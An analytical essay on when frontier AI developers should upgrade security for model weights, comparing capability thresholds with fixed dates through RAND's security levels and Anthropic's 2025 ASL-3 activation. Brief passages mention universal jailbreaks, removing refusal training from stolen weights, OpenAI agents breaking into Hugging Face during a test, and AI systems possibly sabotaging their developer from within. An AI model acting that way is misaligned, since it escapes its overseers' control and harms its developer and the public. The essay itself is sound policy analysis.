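# Capability thresholds or fixed dates: when frontier AI developers should upgrade their security

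## What is being protected, and the two ways of timing an upgrade

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable of their time. They guard those models against theft, and most have promised to strengthen their security as the models improve. People in the field disagree about when those upgrades should happen. Developers have mostly tied each upgrade to a model reaching a certain capability, such as being able to give significant help with biological weapons. Critics argue that the strongest protections take so long to build that developers have to start early and work to fixed dates.

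### Model weights

An attacker would most want to steal the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They hold nearly everything the model has learned, and those of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage. The field takes much of its vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a US research organisation with long ties to national security work.

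Making the weights costs far more than using them. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word). At that price, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but RAND thinks it might be possible to work that out from the weights.

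Nobody can undo such a theft. A company can cancel a stolen password, but a copied file of weights works exactly like the original on any suitable computer. The developer cannot switch it off or find out how many further copies exist. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Those leaks were public, but a spy agency would keep quiet about its copy, and RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years.

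A stolen copy also escapes most of the developer's safeguards, because most of them are not part of the model. When customers use a model through the developer's service, the developer can log and filter their requests and close their accounts. The thief runs the file on his own machines, where none of this applies. Training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests does come with the file, but whoever holds the weights can weaken that training by training the model further. Models whose developers have published the weights give some idea of the result, as the title of CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) indicates.

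### Research methods, tampering and imitation

An attacker may prefer the developer's research methods to its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work to these methods, which it defines as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. Stolen weights give an attacker one finished model to use at once, while a stolen method can improve every model the attacker builds later, but only if the attacker has the chips, data and engineers to build any.

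Methods are also harder to secure than weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some could be explained in a phone call. Protecting them therefore depends much more on limiting who knows what. A developer might reasonably protect the two at different levels, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods.

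Attackers may also tamper with a model, for example by corrupting its training data, so that it behaves as they wish while the developer continues to use it. Security specialists call protection against tampering "integrity" and protection against theft "confidentiality". RAND's 2024 report covers theft but not tampering, though some of its measures, such as regularly checking systems against a trusted baseline, would help with both. A developer could therefore reach a high level on the report's scale without having shown that nobody has altered its models. A later RAND design for high-security facilities, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, is intended to protect against both from the start.

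News reports sometimes also describe distillation as theft. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI have said AI companies based in China do this to American frontier models. The new model imitates the original, but the original's weights are not taken. Guards and locked server rooms do not prevent distillation, because a company can collect the outputs as an ordinary customer. RAND lists distillation among the attacks it considers and recommends limiting how many queries one set of credentials can make.

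### RAND's five attackers and five levels

To build its scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies. It listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, ranging from software flaws and stolen credentials to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for attackers of different strength. RAND then assigned each protective measure, roughly, to the lowest level whose matching attacker could carry out the attack the measure blocks.

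RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access they have for a single operation. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Size of one operation, at most | Security level | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1**: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | **SL1**: likely to stop amateur attempts | Multifactor login; access logs; basic staff training |
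| **OC2**: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | **SL2**: likely to stop most opportunistic professional efforts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware security keys; outside security reviews |
| **OC3**: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | **SL3**: likely to stop crime syndicates or insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
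| **OC4**: standard operations by leading state-level groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | **SL4**: likely to stop most such operations | Isolated storage for weights; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| **OC5**: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | **SL5**: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except for production use; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

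The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 has also put in place everything from SL1 to SL3. Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

Moving from SL3 to SL4 means defending against intelligence services and state-backed groups that target a particular developer. Less capable attackers probably can't carry out eight of the 38 kinds of attack. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that they rank highest. Up to SL3, a developer mostly applies good commercial practice with unusual rigour, but at SL4 it can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and its researchers give up a good deal of convenience. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and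 that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on basic questions about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The SL4 and SL5 lists are best read as informed proposals, which matters because most of the argument over timing concerns those levels.

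The attacker classes may also be out of date. RAND defined them in 2024 by headcount and budget, and AI now lets attackers do more with less of both. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes adversaries who work faster, across a wider range of targets and with fewer resources. In the same month, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). A break-in falls far short of stealing model weights, but by headcount those three belong between OC2 and OC3. If small teams can now do what once took large ones, the same security measures provide less protection than they did in 2024.

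The best public indication of where the leading developers stand is second-hand. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the *Financial Times* cited security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputed the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. But in its own risk report of August 2026, as Faisal describes it, Anthropic acknowledged that neither its safeguards nor those of any other frontier developer cover sophisticated insiders or states that use novel attacks.

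### Thresholds, dates and the time between

RAND's scale lets a developer state how well it protects a model, but RAND says the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". Each developer therefore has to add its own rule for which level a model needs and when each upgrade is due. Developers use two kinds of rule.

Under a **threshold trigger**, a developer upgrades its security when a model reaches a stated capability level, or when the developer can no longer show that the model is below it. Suppose a company promises SL3 protection for any model that could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. It tests each new model and may stay at SL2 as long as the results are clearly below that threshold. It must upgrade to SL3 once a model crosses the threshold or the results become unclear. Anthropic followed this kind of rule when it activated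 its ASL-3 Security Standard in May 2025.

Under **dated hardening**, a developer must upgrade by a set calendar date, whatever models can do by then. The same company might promise to reach SL4 by 1 January 2029. It would have to meet that date even if AI progress had stalled, and would not have to reach SL4 any earlier if progress had sped up.

The choice between capability thresholds and fixed dates depends largely on two lengths of time. **Lead time** is how long a security measure takes to get working once a developer decides to adopt it. **Warning time** is how long a model takes to reach a threshold after the first sign that the threshold is near. If an upgrade takes two years and test results first look worrying six months before a model crosses the threshold, a developer that starts the upgrade then will finish eighteen months late. Until it finishes, it can either hold off on training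 the model or keep the model under security that falls short of its own policy. Delaying the release does not solve this, because thieves can also steal the weights of an unreleased model. If the upgrade takes only three months and the warning time is still six, the developer can wait for the first worrying result and finish three months early.

So the better approach depends on whether warning time or lead time is longer. If warning time is longer, a threshold trigger provides protection when it is needed and spares the developer the expense of building too soon. If lead time is longer, the trigger comes too late, and the developer has to start work before anyone can point to a dangerous model. A fixed date also requires a forecast, because a model may cross the threshold before the date arrives. The developer has to make that forecast when it commits to the date, which is when it has the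 least evidence.

Upgrade time and warning time both vary. A company can require hardware security keys fairly quickly, but secure buildings, staff vetting and trustworthy hardware suppliers take much longer, and RAND expects some SL5 work to need years. Warning time depends on how fast models improve and how well the tests track them. A threshold trigger may therefore work well for SL3 but badly for SL5, so some proposals would have developers build the slow parts now and activate them when models approach a threshold.

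## The case for tying security to capability thresholds

Anthropic published the first policy that tied security to capability thresholds, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It took the idea from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

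### Why a developer might wait

A model's capabilities limit the harm it can do if stolen, so supporters of thresholds conclude that a developer should spend on security in proportion to those capabilities. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic argued for putting the strictest protections on the riskiest models and allowing more flexibility with the rest. Strict protection is expensive. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 Security Standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees, and that standard does not even aim to stop states that target the company specifically. A developer that takes on such costs years before its models are dangerous gets little in return and has fewer people and less money for other work, including safety research.

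Google weighs hacking risks the same way. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks. But it expects automated defences and changes in people's behaviour to limit the damage, and concludes in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that higher security would probably not justify the harm to innovation.

Waiting also gives a developer time to learn what it has to defend against. Anthropic said it could not predict which measures would suit models far beyond the current frontier, and Google likewise leaves some choices until a model reaches a threshold. In 2023, for example, Anthropic's policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. By October 2024, Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for ASL-3 protection,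 and it made the trigger a checkpoint for further testing. If Anthropic had built its security around the 2023 trigger, it would, by its own later judgment, have spent the money too early. However, Anthropic had a financial interest in that judgment, because it would have had to pay for the upgrade.

With a threshold, the deadline also moves when AI progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose a company expects its models to be able to help a novice make a biological weapon in three years. If they can do so after one year, the upgrade is due two years earlier, with no change to the policy. If they never can, the company never has to pay for the upgrade. People who disagree about the pace of AI can therefore accept the same rule, since those who expect slow progress also expect the expense to come late.

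The last argument is that when a developer publishes its rule in advance, outsiders can check whether a model crossed the threshold and whether the promised security was in place. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its findings, to notify the US government when a model needed more than the basic standard, and to commission an outside review about once a year. It hoped other companies would copy the arrangement.

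I find no comparable advantage over dates here, because anyone can read a calendar, while a developer runs most of the capability tests itself.

The outside review covered only procedure, not whether the security worked. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic later acknowledged a further problem. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could bring heavy costs or even a pause.

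### How a trigger works: Anthropic's policy of May 2025

Version 2.2 of the RSP, which took effect on 14 May 2025, is the most fully worked-out example. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026.

The policy had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. Anthropic compared what these people could do with the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. CBRN-4 concerned help to state programmes, and Anthropic defined it as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

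Two more thresholds dealt with automated AI research. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully do the job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. AI R&D-5 meant a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, to two years' worth in one. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run were worth a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold progress a year, so two years' worth is 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

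Anthropic required ASL-3 security for models that reached the CBRN-3 or AI R&D-4 capability thresholds. ASL-3 had to protect model weights against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It also had to protect them against employees, except those who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic excluded states that specifically target the company, because it expected further tests to confirm that a model at this level would add little to their ability to do harm.

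The policy required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against state-level attackers, for AI R&D-5, and Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to need ASL-4 as well. But Anthropic never specified what ASL-4 would include. It promised only to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. That may leave enough time for a measure that takes weeks, but not for constructing a secure building.

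Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested thoroughly. A model qualified after either a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that expresses all progress as if it came from extra computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Anthropic ran a full assessment of any such model, ideally within about a month. Its staff had to identify the most likely routes to harm, test the model for the skills involved and forecast how much the results might improve with further training. They also had to test versions of the model without refusal training, because a thief could remove that training.

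Unless Anthropic could show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the decision. Anthropic acknowledged that for a long period it might be unable either to show that a model was close to a threshold or to rule out the danger. The rule would still require the upgrade during that period, so a trigger of this kind can take effect some time before a model is dangerous.

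If Anthropic lacked the ASL-3 security that a model needed, it could use a quicker substitute that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on a single-purpose isolated network. If no substitute was good enough, it had to delete the weights, though it thought this would rarely be necessary. It also had to pause the training of any other model that became as capable as the first until the ASL-3 standard was in place. The rule therefore covered training and storage as well as public release, which is necessary if the aim is to prevent theft.

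The policy also included some early preparation, with a checkpoint set below the AI research thresholds. The checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. By the time a model reached it, Anthropic aimed to have met the ASL-3 Security Standard or to be close to it. The policy had no similar checkpoint for starting work on ASL-4.

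### How the frameworks compare

OpenAI has two main thresholds in each field, "High" and "Critical". Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and is the only one of the three companies below to attach a RAND level to each. The table covers Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), and version 3.1 of Google's framework (April 2026).

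| Developer and threshold | Security required | RAND level named | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**: CBRN-3; AI R&D-4 | ASL-3 | None | Training, storage and release |
| **Anthropic**: CBRN-4; AI R&D-5 | ASL-4, not yet defined (expected for CBRN-4, a minimum for AI R&D-5) | None | Training, storage and release |
| **OpenAI**: High | General security controls | None | Before release |
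| **OpenAI**: Critical | Not specified in 2025 | None | During development as well |
| **Google**: serious help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation | SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | "SL2+" | Further development and release |
| **Google**: AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Stronger limits on access and on copying data out | SL3 | Further development and release |
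| **Google**: full automation of any team working on AI capabilities | Isolation of weights and stronger data-centre security | SL4, for the whole field to adopt | Further development and release |

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the companies' safety policies, lists security controls among OpenAI's responses to High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. But OpenAI describes those controls only in general terms. AI Lab Watch found that OpenAI did not say which attackers they should stop, and judged the controls to be about SL2 or slightly better.

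Google carries out its formal assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. If the model has reached a threshold, Google applies the security condition to further development as well. It can meet that condition by reaching the recommended level or by judging that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Weak security elsewhere in the industry could therefore justify weak security at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic also reserved the right to lower their requirements if a competitor went ahead without comparable safeguards.

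The companies also disagree about how much security the same danger calls for. For a model that could help small groups build biological weapons, Anthropic required ASL-3, while Google recommends SL2+. Google grants that a leak could be highly damaging, but it argues against a higher level because the people who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and probably could not mount a theft at RAND's OC3 level. This assumes that the thief and the eventual user are the same. A crime syndicate could steal the weights and sell them, or a state could steal and publish them, and people with few resources would then have the model. Anthropic's reason for leaving targeted state attacks out of ASL-3 has the same weakness.

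Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds for automated AI research that are far apart. Anthropic would have required state-level protection once AI progress ran at twice its historical pace. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical, as AI Lab Watch quotes it, is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The other is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. A model could therefore have needed ASL-4 at Anthropic while remaining below Critical at OpenAI.

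### Triggers that have fired outside Anthropic

In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding testing, working with outside experts and adding security controls. It was acting before the models crossed the threshold, as the theory of threshold triggers requires.

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Those safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatic filters and action against abusive users. They make the model harder to misuse through OpenAI's service but do not protect its weights from theft.

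The clearest case is OpenAI's Astra model. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of test results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. As under Anthropic's policy, doubt was enough to trigger the response. OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, better protection and encryption of weights, and more monitoring. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

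A separate event makes it harder to say how much the threshold achieved by itself. Shortly before, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. In response, OpenAI had already begun to tighten security on its research systems, and it paused some training for two weeks. It reported great cost and delays to its research in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The new monitoring alone used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitored.

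OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later. So a threshold can make a developer stop work, even at considerable expense. But less than four weeks passed between the first announcement and the release. That is enough time for encryption and stricter access rules, but far too little for new buildings or trustworthy hardware.

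Much of the new security was also meant to contain the model rather than to keep spies out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and enhanced access controls for checkpoints (saved copies of a model), which are the measures most directly relevant to theft. Three months after the release, the reviews reported by the *Financial Times* still rated OpenAI no higher than SL3.

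On 30 September, Google also withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Restricting access guards against misuse but does not make the weights harder to steal, so it is not a security upgrade.

### Nevo's objection: grave dangers, weak security

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, who helped write RAND's 2024 report, argued that the companies had set their security requirements too low. Nevo wrote that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event, which would leave those models open to crime syndicates and insiders. Nevo also objected that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism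 significantly more likely. Nevo argued that competition discourages developers from doing more, and that they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft.

Google has since answered part of this criticism with its SL2+ standard, which is designed to address insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, the attackers that Nevo said SL2 would miss. Google says only that SL2+ "may include" measures such as dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks, round-the-clock incident response and practice attacks that imitate advanced hacking groups. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the change but noted that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability. Google also still recommends less than SL3 for a model that could contribute to mass killing.

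OpenAI has done more to answer this question in practice than in its written rules. The controls it introduced for Astra are concrete, but it chose them after the model had already caused concern. In its August and September announcements, OpenAI did not specify which class of attacker the controls should stop from stealing the weights. In May 2026, it had published a Frontier Governance Framework, with a section on security, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

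Nevo's criticism matters for timing, because a developer cannot start building protection that its policy has not yet specified. In 2025, Anthropic had not specified ASL-4 and OpenAI had not specified its response to Critical, and those two levels would require the slowest work. The criticism is not an argument against thresholds themselves, because a developer could attach SL4 or SL5 to any threshold.

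## Anthropic's ASL-3 activation in May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Security Standard. Until then, the company had kept all its models at ASL-2, a basic standard meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. This was the first time its threshold policy had led it to raise its security, and it published enough during the process for outsiders to date most of the steps.

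### From the first policy to activation

Anthropic set out the ASL-3 standard in September 2023, when its current model was Claude 2. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal an ASL-3 model's weights, and that states could not do so "without significant expense". The policy required Anthropic to have this security in place before it trained such a model, and to pause training if its tests showed warning signs before then. Anthropic had already started on some of the measures, and it expected the requirement to be difficult to meet and to become relevant "in the next year or two".

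Anthropic also tried to build in some warning time. It planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, using tests designed to flag a model while it was still about a sixfold increase short of being dangerous. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold margin because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support an exact figure.

Anthropic's record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a list of planned ASL-3 security controls from the same month. Anthropic intended to give staff different clearance levels, provide research tools that work without direct access to the weights, and plant fake weights to expose intruders. The list was not binding, but Anthropic noted that many of the measures were already in place.

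Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, after testing six versions during development. The results were complicated enough that the team running the tests and the team checking its conclusions needed several extra rounds of review. They concluded that the model was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2. But it had improved in every area they tested, and people who used it in trials did somewhat better at tasks chosen to stand in for weapons work. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported a "substantial probability" that the next model would need ASL-3 and significant progress in preparing for it.

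Anthropic had raised a similar alarm in 2023, when it saw a real risk that the generation after Claude 2 would need ASL-3, but none of its models did for well over a year. This time, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protection even if it had not yet established that the model needed it. It wanted to be ready before the requirement applied, and it expected the first version of the safeguards to need substantial correction. Anthropic also thought that acting early would simplify releases, since a model near a threshold takes longer to assess.

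Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model launched alongside it, improved less, and Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for that model.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, though it had not confirmed that the model had. It was still testing the model on the day of release and might return to ASL-2 if the later results were favorable. Anthropic presented the activation as a precaution, which is only partly right. Under its policy, an unclear result counted as a crossed threshold, so it had little choice about the activation, although its early preparation was voluntary.

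| Date | Step | Days before activation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | First policy defines ASL-3 | 611 |
| 15 October 2024 | Policy rewritten; list of planned controls published | 219 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet released, with a warning about the next model | 87 |
| 31 March 2025 | Version 2.1 takes effect | 52 |
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 takes effect and narrows the standard on insiders | 8 |
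| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 released under ASL-3 | 0 |

### The security measures

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a programme of more than 100 new controls. Anthropic first listed the ways a thief might reach the weights, such as infecting an employee's laptop, tampering with software the company relies on, breaking into an office or exploiting a badly configured cloud server. It then chose controls to block each route.

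The least conventional control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This helps the defender because a model's weights are far larger than a password and take much longer to send. Suppose they take up two terabytes. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours. With a limit of ten megabits per second, the copy would take more than eighteen days, during which the security team could notice the unusual traffic and block it.

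In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary. It expected them to become tight enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an intruder who had already taken over much of its network. Setting the limits had a more immediate benefit, because staff first had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems. Anthropic also saw the limits as a step towards isolated networks, which it thought it might eventually need. But such limits do little to protect research methods, and they cannot stop someone from carrying a disk out of a building.

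Access to the weights now required two people. The employee requesting it had to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expired automatically. An attacker who hijacked one employee's account was therefore less likely to reach the weights. Anthropic had publicly discussed this control in July 2023, two months before its first policy.

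Anthropic introduced an allowlist that let only approved programs run on company devices, which stops less sophisticated malware. It also required engineers to cryptographically sign changes to the most sensitive code, so that others could check who made each change, and required extra reviewers for some changes. Anthropic used its Claude models to help review routine changes and reported no significant loss of engineering speed.

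By then 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range the company had anticipated in its policy. A year earlier it had put the share at around 8 per cent and expected it to grow. The two counts may use different definitions, and because the company was growing fast, the number of security staff may have risen even if their share fell. Still, the figure gives no sign that Anthropic moved an unusually large share of its workforce into security for the upgrade.

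Outside auditors had examined an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic expected its first implementation to be imperfect, and its remaining tasks included reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. So the standard was in force on 22 May, but some controls did not yet apply everywhere.

### Who the standard left out

By 2025 Anthropic no longer promised to make theft expensive for states in general. It had excluded states that specifically target the company, along with about ten non-state groups with resources or backing on the scale of a state.

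Eight days before activation, Anthropic also narrowed the range of insider threats that the standard covers. Both versions of the policy list employees among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, but Anthropic changed a footnote to that list. In version 2.1, it promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promised to mitigate only "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people without access to systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who has such access or can request it temporarily.

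| Employee who might steal the weights | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Has such access or can request it, and acts alone | Covered, under the promise to mitigate most insider risk | Excluded |
| Works for a foreign state | Excluded if highly sophisticated | Excluded |

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the new definition depends entirely on access, not skill. An ordinary engineer with a grudge and the right permissions would count as sophisticated. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop an employee with sensitive access, so after the change Anthropic's standard was weaker than SL3 on this point.

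Anthropic still required two-party approval for these employees, who need access to the weights, and said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. But it no longer had to show that those defences were good enough before training or releasing an ASL-3 model.

When Anthropic made the change, which it described as minor, it argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was less likely to result from theft of the weights than from a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the safeguards. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic reasoned that those employees add little to the risk. ASL-3 also applied to models that could do the job of a junior AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic was mainly worried that the AI systems themselves might sabotage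 the company from within, which does not depend on theft.

### The dispute over the change

The day after activation, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. He welcomed the new protections but doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees had access to systems that process weights. If this group included everyone who works with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, it could be a large share of the technical staff.

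He also argued that a company cannot neatly separate insiders from outsiders. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic's defences would not stop the employee, they might not stop the hackers either, although Anthropic still promised strong protection against organised cybercrime under ASL-3. Two-party approval partly addresses this objection, since one stolen account is no longer enough, but it helps less if employees can get at the weights in ways that do not require approval.

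Greenblatt had some sympathy for Anthropic's position on biological weapons. But he pointed out that people might steal a model because it is valuable, even if they have no interest in weapons, and that copies could then spread widely. Many people would then be using a model without safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic said it feared most. He found the argument about AI research even weaker. A model able to replace junior researchers could speed up a rival's work considerably, and ASL-3 had to be enough for every such model until one reached the much higher threshold for ASL-4.

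Greenblatt's most serious suspicion was that Anthropic may have been in breach of its own policy until 14 May. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it, which presumably happened some time before the release. If Anthropic's measures already met the old standard, it is hard to see why it changed the standard that week. Greenblatt allowed for innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. The public dates fit either account, because Anthropic did not publish when it concluded that Opus 4 might need ASL-3.

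Habryka (2025) renewed the argument later that year in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He noted that Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams, yet stored copies in the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run Claude. A senior executive at one of those companies could give such a team physical access to the machines, and Habryka believed that a competent team could then extract the weights. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider this worth the risk within a year at only about 6 per cent, but objected that Anthropic's written promise made no exception for it.

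Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that the company had extended ASL-3 protections to all the environments where it deploys its models, including the cloud. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the scenario fell outside the policy because of the change of 14 May. On his reading, "insiders" can include people at partner companies who have access to the relevant systems. Habryka objected that readers would take the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

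Later in the exchange, Karnofsky explained that he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights themselves. The policy uses a broader phrase, access to systems that process weights, and even after asking around he was not sure why. This does not show that the weights were poorly protected. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. But six months after the change, a senior employee could not explain the phrase that decided whom the standard covered, and outsiders had even less chance of checking whether Anthropic met it.

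### How long the upgrade took

Anthropic activated ASL-3 just over 20 months after it first defined the standard and 87 days after it warned that the next model might need it. Neither figure measures lead time well. The 20 months include periods when the company may have done little, and many of the controls were in place by October 2024. The 87 days leave out everything Anthropic had finished by February 2025, so a company that started from nothing at the time of the warning might well have needed longer.

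Anthropic probably also had less than 87 days of useful warning, because the weights of Opus 4 needed protection before the release. It could rely on such a late warning only because it had begun preparing long before.

A fixed date might have worked as well as the capability threshold, or slightly worse. In September 2023 Anthropic expected the requirement to matter within one or two years, and it did. A deadline at the early end of that forecast would have put ASL-3 security in place about eight months before Opus 4's release, but one at the late end would have let the company finish four months after it.

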